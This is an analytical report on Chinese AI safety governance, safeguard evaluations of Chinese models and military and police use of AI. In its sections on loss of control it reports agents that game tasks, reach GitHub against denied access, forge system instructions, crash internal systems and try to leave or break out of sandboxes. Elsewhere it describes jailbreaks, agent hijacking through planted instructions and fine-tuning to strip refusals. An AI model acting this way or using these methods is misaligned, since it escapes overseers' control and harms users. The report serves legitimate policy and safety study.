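The idea of safety in Version 3.0 is broader than in most American documents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column, points out that the drafters included threats to the state's ideology and counted foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. The drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority", while asking for timely action on risks to human survival. They do not say which should prevail when a developer has to choose between the two.

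This version has more practical content. It has five risk levels, with detailed rules to follow for each industry, and an appendix on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to the column, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve dangerous operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials when retiring it.

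But China still lacks much of the testing needed to make such advice effective. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's centre for data and technology support, said China urgently needed to add regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the centre among the bodies that prepared 3.0. Wang's statement is strong evidence, because an official had little reason to volunteer it during the framework's launch week. Another expert described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. If it works, it could supply what the standard for chatbots lacks.

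### Rules for agents

Chinese regulators are moving faster on AI agents than on other frontier systems. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard reports that developers must improve their ability to notice when an agent behaves improperly, intervene, block the behaviour and recover from it. They should also tell users what an agent has decided by itself and leave the final decision to the user.

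An agent that deletes a customer's files and one that copies itself to another server are both out of control in this sense, so the policy covers both ordinary failures and the danger that safety researchers worry about. But it doesn't set a standard for compliance, and a duty to "improve" is hard to enforce until someone decides how quickly a developer has to stop an agent, and in what share of cases.

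TC260 is trying to work out such details. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 90-page report in which the committee identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are everyday ones such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. The report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the committee's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

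China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which may be its most important step. It would have more legal force than the recommended standard for chatbots. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. His organisation has joined TC260's working group, so he is well informed but not independent. The standard's value will depend on its tests and on whether it covers agents that developers use internally.

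On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems, so she seemed to have the right danger in mind. That month Concordia AI also reported that the CAC had drawn attention to the risks of combining AI with biology.

One binding rule applies to research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution can pay an outside centre to review a project, but the same centre can't do both reviews.

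Committee review covers part of the gap left by the chatbot rules, because a committee can stop a dangerous experiment long before there is a product. But its effectiveness depends largely on the reviewers. Concordia AI notes that two state-linked institutes were still planning the committees' standards for judging risk, and a committee of a company's own employees may hesitate to block the company's most valuable project.

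### Many narrow rules and no general law

Beijing has usually written a separate rule for each new product or problem. Its regulation on AI companions, in force since July 2026, bans virtual partners and family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. Regulators weakened other provisions before the final text. The draft required a person to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. The mandatory standard for agents could similarly lose some of its stricter parts.

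The late-2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they created no new binding duties for developers and didn't address the use of AI in cyberattacks. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI emergencies, but these don't directly address frontier risks either. The commerce ministry's draft export ban on hacking tools, from October 2026, deals with misuse more directly, but it is a foreign trade rule.

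A general AI law could replace this patchwork, and three groups of legal scholars had each proposed one by April 2026. The latest draft, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. It would limit the state's use of AI and prohibit "large-scale unlawful surveillance". But the party that controls the police also controls the law, so it can decide which surveillance is unlawful.

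Two articles in state media that month argued against a comprehensive law, mainly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. One said the conditions were "not ripe". Reuters reports that a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Research is an early stage, and Sun was speaking to foreigners, so this is weak evidence that a law is close.

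### What companies have promised

Chinese developers have also made promises that no law requires. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks would be severe enough to stop them from developing or releasing a model. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and the other large Chinese developers did not join the pledge.

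More Chinese companies joined when the initiative was Chinese. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be open about what the models can and can't do. Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project, which reports his remark, also cautions that the party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists are free to do. A company that sincerely promises to be open about risks may still have to keep quiet about one that embarrasses the government.

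The alliance's partners renewed the commitments in Shanghai in July 2025 and added sections on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to IThome, a Chinese technology site. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that serves as the alliance's secretariat, said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing, which made the promises easier to check than a general pledge to be responsible.

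Disclosure has been poor so far, judging by how few published test results SemiAnalysis found. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI jointly wrote a framework for managing frontier risks. The framework resembles what companies promised in Seoul, but a laboratory and a safety organisation cannot commit a commercial developer to stopping.

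The signs from 2026 are better. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights goes further, committing the company to withhold a model under stated conditions. It is hard to know how much the voluntary commitments influenced these steps, because ByteDance and Z.ai acted in the months around Xi's speech and the break-in at Hugging Face, when Chinese companies had plenty of other reasons to look careful.

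## Do the safeguards in Chinese models work?

The leading Chinese models refuse most openly harmful requests. Their safeguards often fail when people try to get around them, and they rarely stop a model from helping with hacking. The models resist misuse better than they did in 2025, but there is much less evidence that developers have become better at controlling them.

### DeepSeek in 2025, GLM-5.2 in 2026

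In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

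Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also easy to hijack. In hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The DeepSeek agents were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The American models in the study included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, so open weights alone probably don't explain gaps this large.

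DeepSeek's own technical papers reported a jailbreaking rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* DeepSeek said a separate risk-control system had solved the problem. Alibaba's lower rate suggests that some of the problem was specific to DeepSeek, although China Media Project also got an Alibaba chatbot to give dangerous instructions.

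By the following summer the results were more mixed. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The testers gave it 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. None of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

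GLM-5.2 did much worse when the testers gave it hacking work. It never refused on 10 tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals do the same work to repair flaws, so training a model to refuse it would also turn away legitimate users.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The result is evidence that the model's refusals are weak, but it doesn't establish that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

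In these safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' service safeguards on, as they are for the public, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without adding any filters. This is a fair measure of what a stranger can do with each model. It is a less fair measure of how carefully Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, because some of the American advantage may come from the filters. Z.ai's own website may also be safer than the version CAISI tested.

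### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) used two main exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

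| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route through it, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

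K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so its low scores reflect limited skill. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have distilled K3 from the answers of American models whose filters block advanced hacking. If so, those filters limited K3's hacking ability more than anything Moonshot built into it.

The testers switched off the American models' service safeguards to measure the most that each model could do. The publicly available American models have those safeguards on, so the table compares abilities and doesn't show that American models are more dangerous to offer to the public. Switching off the American safeguards doesn't affect the finding about K3's own safeguards.

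UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that safeguards hardly interfered when the institute tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but the refusals did not persist. UK AISI was measuring ability and gave no refusal rate, so this is weaker evidence than CAISI's work on GLM-5.2.

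Moonshot changed its approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 24 October. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed data related to hacking from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments. On Moonshot's own test of hacking ability, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but not reversed it. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

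According to Colville, China's commerce ministry had proposed its export ban on 16 October, covering AI with strong hacking abilities. Eight days is too short to train a large model on new data, so Moonshot must have begun filtering before the ministry published the draft. The company may have known about the proposal in advance, or it may have been reacting to the tests of K3 in July.

Moonshot's refusal training remained easy to defeat. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers tried to bypass its safeguards (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

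K3.1 Pro would seem extremely safe to a regulator who asked it only plain questions, and it would presumably easily meet the refusal rate in China's chatbot standard. Even after its refusals fail, its answers about hacking may be less useful because of the missing training data. The curbs Moonshot announced did not cover biology or chemistry.

The company has also been slow to respond to outsiders. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI security, told Moonshot on 27 July that it had got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Moonshot asked for more information only after the BBC contacted it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Moonshot said it welcomed independent evaluation and that its models usually refuse such requests in internal tests. The claim about refusals is consistent with FAR.AI's result for direct questions. Mindgard did not establish whether the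 models' answers would have worked in practice.

### Models that ignore limits

Evidence about loss of control is thinner, and much of it concerns both American and Chinese models. Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises the platform's report for the third quarter of 2025, only 40% of models scored above 80 for safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models stayed above 80 in every test.

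The models scored worse on honesty. Only four scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and its *AI Safety in China* newsletter soon reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A new version of a test can change scores even if the models stay the same, so the size of the increase is less informative than the earlier difference between misuse and loss of control.

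This split is plausible because refusal training mostly concerns what a model will say, while losing control of an agent usually begins with reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on a task. For example, an agent scored on whether it solves a programming problem may learn to look for the answer online if it has internet access. As it becomes more skilled, it can find more ways to do so.

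In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, searched the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 for reports of models misbehaving. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek all reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot wrote that its model K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early testing. DeepSeek disclosed the most. One of its models reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the developers had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.

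A team at Alibaba compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The team did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. The ranking may be biased because Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but Alibaba had no obvious reason to invent bad behaviour by its own model.

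Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly configured sandbox or attacked an outside company during testing. But Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Both accounts can be true if that environment was misconfigured. Both papers describe the same tendency to cheat that OpenAI blamed for its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

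The Chinese safety company Fangcun AI also found the problem in a newer model, DeepSeek 4.1, which sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun reported large improvements too, with results close to or equal to those of leading closed models in several areas. The Global Times is a state-run newspaper and gave no figures for these improvements, so they are less credible than the problem it reported.

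### Political answers

The effects of content control are easy to measure. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Later that year CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, a larger set of questions in four languages and calculated what share of the party's talking points its answers agreed with. They agreed with about 26% in Chinese, similar to the most censored DeepSeek model, but only 7% in English. CAISI found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

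One explanation is that Moonshot trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, who care most about what people in China read. Another is that the model picked up the party's views from Chinese text, much of which has already passed through censors. The score fits both explanations. In either case, the language gap matters less for political control than for protection against weapons. A government can get much of what it wants from censorship that works only in Chinese, but instructions for a nerve agent are as dangerous in Spanish as they are in Chinese.

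Chinese developers may put more work into censorship than into preventing misuse, but the political scores and weak hacking safeguards don't prove it. CAISI measured how often models repeat the party's views when asked an ordinary question, while the most alarming misuse results come from deliberate attacks. A better comparison would attack one model's political and weapons refusals with equal effort. If only the political refusals held, it would be hard to argue that Moonshot or DeepSeek lacked the skill to build strong safeguards.

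### What the developers do

Some Chinese work on frontier risks is ambitious. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between agents. These areas include most of what the standard for public chatbots leaves out. The laboratory defines "yellow lines" and "red lines" in them as early warnings. Its latest report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

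According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This gave defenders time to fix those flaws, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from using the published model to find others.

Z.ai also kept a public list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but it later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Colville concludes that even a laboratory that wants to disclose such findings needs the government's permission. There may be good security reasons to report flaws to an official body first, but outsiders lost one of the few ways to check what the model could do.

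In October 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a separate department for alignment and preparedness in its AI research unit, Seed. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend and within the limits they set. The department's head reports directly to the head of Seed, and its responsibilities include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Chinese laboratories had mostly handled such work as part of general corporate compliance, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier developer among them to separate it.

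Many of the department's first members came from existing teams, so the change is partly a reorganisation. But ByteDance was also looking for 10 more researchers and promised computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The computing power matters more than the new hires. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* attributes the safety problems of some Chinese models partly to American export controls, which leave laboratories with little computing power to spare for testing.

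DeepSeek says it tests its models for safety throughout development and uses safety data in training. According to Mint, it also advises people who build agents to restrict the agents' permissions and require human approval for important operations. These measures are sensible, but the description comes from the company itself. DeepSeek also published an account of how its agents misbehaved, which is better evidence that it takes the problem seriously, since it gained no obvious advantage by doing so.

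Other companies disclose less. Colville found MiniMax the most secretive, because it wrote about reward hacking in mathematics and chatbots but did not say whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes. When the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, graded nine AI companies in July 2026, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey. Neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, so such silence isn't limited to Chinese companies.

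China does not seem to have a public body that does what CAISI and UK AISI do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the country's safety association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute behind the industry's voluntary commitments, does run safety assessments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Registration is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest safeguards can choose not to take part.

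### Rival testers and trailing models

Much of the evidence against Chinese models comes from the United States government, which wants American companies to win. In its AI Action Plan, the government told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI also keeps some of its safeguard questions private. There are good reasons not to publish dangerous questions, but others can't fully check the work without them.

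Others besides CAISI have found these weaknesses, which weakens the objection. UK AISI found much the same thing about hacking, and although it belongs to an American ally, ASPI describes it as internationally known for its impartiality. Struppek and colleagues defeated Kimi's refusals independently of either government. DeepSeek reported its own high jailbreaking rate, and Fangcun criticised a Chinese model in a Chinese state newspaper. CAISI also credited GLM-5.2 with resisting jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese models, which would be unexpected from a purely political exercise. Lutnick's boasts are a reason to ignore his summary, but CAISI's measurements are probably sound.

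A harder objection is that Chinese models need fewer safeguards because they are less capable. CAISI estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that the Chinese frontier was about eight months behind the American one. American companies strengthened their protections against biological weapons once their models reached a certain level of capability, and a developer whose model was well short of that level could reasonably do less. This is a partial defence of DeepSeek's record in 2025.

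This defence is weak for the models Chinese developers released in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 could occasionally complete an attack on a small, poorly defended network by itself, and the company was already planning to publish the model's weights. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm". Their hacking ability may have reached it before he spoke. Ding and Anderson report that in October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

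## Do authoritarian armies, police and importing states keep the safeguards?

A model that refuses to help destroy a bridge is safer for the public and less useful to an army. An artillery officer who asks which charge will bring down a concrete span uses much the same words as a terrorist would, so training a model to refuse the terrorist also makes it refuse the officer. Censors have a similar problem, because a chatbot for the Chinese public has to avoid forbidden political speech, but a model that sorts social media posts for a censor has to recognise that speech in all its variations. Democratic armies also dislike such limits, and the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over them.

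A state that holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards itself. Its engineers collect questions of the kind they want answered, pair each with a full answer, and fine-tune the model on these pairs until it no longer refuses such questions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that the computing needed to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars. The committee was arguing against the use of Chinese models in American business, which may have biased its estimate, but a defence ministry could easily pay ten times as much.

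Outsiders may not find out whether a government has kept a model's safeguards. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that holding the weights lets the Chinese government and military run a model entirely offline and fine-tune it on classified data.

But an army has reason to keep some safeguards, because soldiers also want a model that follows its operator's instructions, ignores orders planted by an enemy and flags uncertain answers.

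### A military chatbot built on Llama

In the best-known case, six Chinese researchers adapted an American model for military use. In June 2024 they published a paper on ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering commanders' questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), they fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on military dialogue. They wanted later versions to help with strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

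Meta's terms prohibited military use, and one of its policy directors called any use by the PLA unauthorised, but the company had little means of enforcing the ban against people who already had the weights. Meta also said the role of a single outdated American model was irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT was very capable. Its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in a normal training run. She was probably right about its abilities, but removing a safeguard takes much less data than teaching a skill, so 100,000 dialogues were probably enough to change which military questions the model would refuse.

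Days after the news about ChatBIT, Meta allowed American military contractors to use Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that the Chinese researchers had put the model to more or less the same use without permission. From then on, Meta's terms depended more on which army was using Llama than on what it was used for. That is a reasonable position for an American company, but it makes its earlier ban on military use a weak example of a safety measure that China ignored.

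### From tenders to working systems

The PLA has since shown most interest in Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a tender from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that would translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another sought a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a practice ground for hackers) with DeepSeek built in and functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another tender asked for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

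A model that refused to attack or deceive anyone could not do these jobs. But the suppliers may have had few safeguards to remove. Chinese models rarely refused hacking tasks in the American and British tests, so their public versions may already be close to what the PLA wants for hacking.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Tenders show what military units want, and the three warn that these do not show whether suppliers produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. Most of the tenders had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they were for experiments. The collection excludes classified projects, so it could also understate the PLA's work on AI.

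Few tenders name DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens over six months in 2025, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Journalists whose report appeared in The Jerusalem Post saw a dozen tenders from that year but could not verify all the ones the foundation collected.

Most reports of actual use concern non-combat work. According to Chinese media reports cited by Notebookcheck, PLA hospitals and support units, the People's Armed Police and some defence mobilisation offices already run DeepSeek's models. A senior engineer at the institute that designs some of China's fighter jets said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes only that the PLA has "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work.

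Chinese military researchers have also distilled closed American models. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

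Anthropic warns that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards, and this case shows how easily that can happen. A summary of code is an ordinary, helpful answer, so the new model's training data would have contained no refusals, and OpenAI's filters would have been unlikely to block the requests.

This evidence makes it very likely that the PLA wants models without the usual refusals, and fairly likely that some units have them. It does not prove that the PLA relies on such models for combat, and no outsider has tested a PLA version to see what it still refuses.

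### Why a soldier wants a reliable machine

Chinese military writers share many of the worries of civilian safety researchers. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study of their work, many fear that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians and fire on its own side. They also seem worried that the PLA's standards and testing are not good enough. Even a commander with no sympathy for the public has reason to share these concerns, because he may lose a battle if his drones choose the wrong targets.

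The Jamestown Foundation describes a paper in which experts at a Chinese army academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes added that the tests used small samples and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Other analysts feared that officers would lose oversight of lethal operations if they could not inspect the model's reasoning.

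Supporters of wide deployment answered with a plan to verify the models, trace them with watermarks and require several forms of identification from users. These are sensible precautions against tampering and theft, but they do not limit what an authorised officer may ask the model to do.

The PLA's distrust of its own officers gives it a reason to rely more on AI. Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for officers whose judgement it does not trust. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* adds that if corruption persists in the high ranks, the leadership could use AI in command to bypass disloyal generals. This seems dangerous for human control, since a leader who installs software because he distrusts his officers will not want them to overrule it often.

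China's official statements favour human control over military AI but would still allow many autonomous weapons. Reuters reported that in September 2026 Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments to be cautious to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. China has also agreed with the United States that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In a working paper submitted to UN talks in 2022, China called other autonomous weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, acted without human control throughout their mission, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and could learn to do things their makers did not expect. Read literally, this definition covers only weapons that meet all five conditions. It would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off. Few generals would want a weapon that met all five conditions,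 so China would give up very little by accepting a ban on such weapons.

Military research is already making it harder to keep a person in charge. In another paper covered by NDTV, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could support navigation and targeting even after the enemy cut communications. An army has reason to want this because jamming is common in war, but nobody can call the drone back once the connection is gone.

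Democracies are not clearly better on this point. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The only five to vote against were the United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against it. At a conference in Geneva the following month, governments gave experts two years to draft an agreement but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

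### Police and censors

Most surveillance AI has no built-in refusals for a state to remove. A face recognition system compares a picture with a database and returns a match, whoever the person is. Probasco and colleagues note that most if not all large Chinese cities already have cameras with such systems. These systems do not depend on frontier models, so even perfect safeguards in chatbots would not prevent this kind of repression.

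The PLA wants such tools too, although population control is not its main job. In its tenders, it asked for cameras that recognise masked faces, storage for at least five million faces, and terminals that exchange information with the police mobile network. In one tender, it sought software to screen the online activity of thousands of people and find out whether they used VPNs, which can get around internet censorship. The tenders often leave it unclear whom the army wants to watch, so some of these people may be its own soldiers.

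Language models could let the police read and combine far more information than officers can by hand. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese police are building DeepSeek into video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds, and are testing it for combining case files and advising officers on patrol. An article in a police college journal recommends DeepSeek for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. But most of these projects are still pilots, and police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents.

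China's safety standard for public chatbots offers little protection here. Its rules on discrimination would not cover a police system that singled out members of an ethnic minority.

Foreign safeguards have not stopped censors from getting help either. NDTV reports that researchers at the North University of China used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts. Refusal training would rarely catch a request to make up sample posts, because it looks harmless. Restricting who may use the model was a more promising barrier, but the researchers used Claude even though Anthropic doesn't sell it in China.

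### Russia and the Gulf states

Russia builds its own language models, although none is near the frontier. The best known are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. The country's main text on responsible AI is a voluntary code of ethics, which companies began to sign in 2021. Its recommendations cover only civilian systems, not the army's. A 2024 law requires companies that test AI under special legal regimes to insure themselves against the harm it may cause. This could make developers more careful in civilian work, but it doesn't address military use.

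The Gulf monarchies look more open to foreign safety standards, partly because they need American chips. Two developers from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. G42 later published a framework that covers biological and cyber risks. TII releases the weights of its Falcon models, so whatever it promises about its own testing, it can't control what a police force does with a downloaded copy.

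The chip deals come with security conditions, mainly meant to keep American technology from reaching China. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

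The conditions contain much less about how the buyer's own government uses AI. Microsoft and G42 promised to comply with laws on responsible AI, but there was little American law on the subject. An inspector can count the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre to confirm that nobody has shipped them to China, but the count would not show whether the models running on those chips still refuse to help build a cyberweapon.

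Even restricting access to the chips is difficult. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory issued a tender in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from export to China, to run research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a supplier that could give it access to Nvidia chips through a supercomputer elsewhere. The tenders show that PLA units keep trying to get these chips, but not how many they receive.

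### Iran, North Korea and the limits of supply

A foreign supplier has the most control when the customer uses a closed model through a service. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian hackers used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed group, mainly to research targets and write phishing messages. North Koreans used it to draft cover letters, apparently for workers who hide their identity to get programming jobs abroad. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get such jobs at large American companies and then to do the work. Anthropic banned the accounts.

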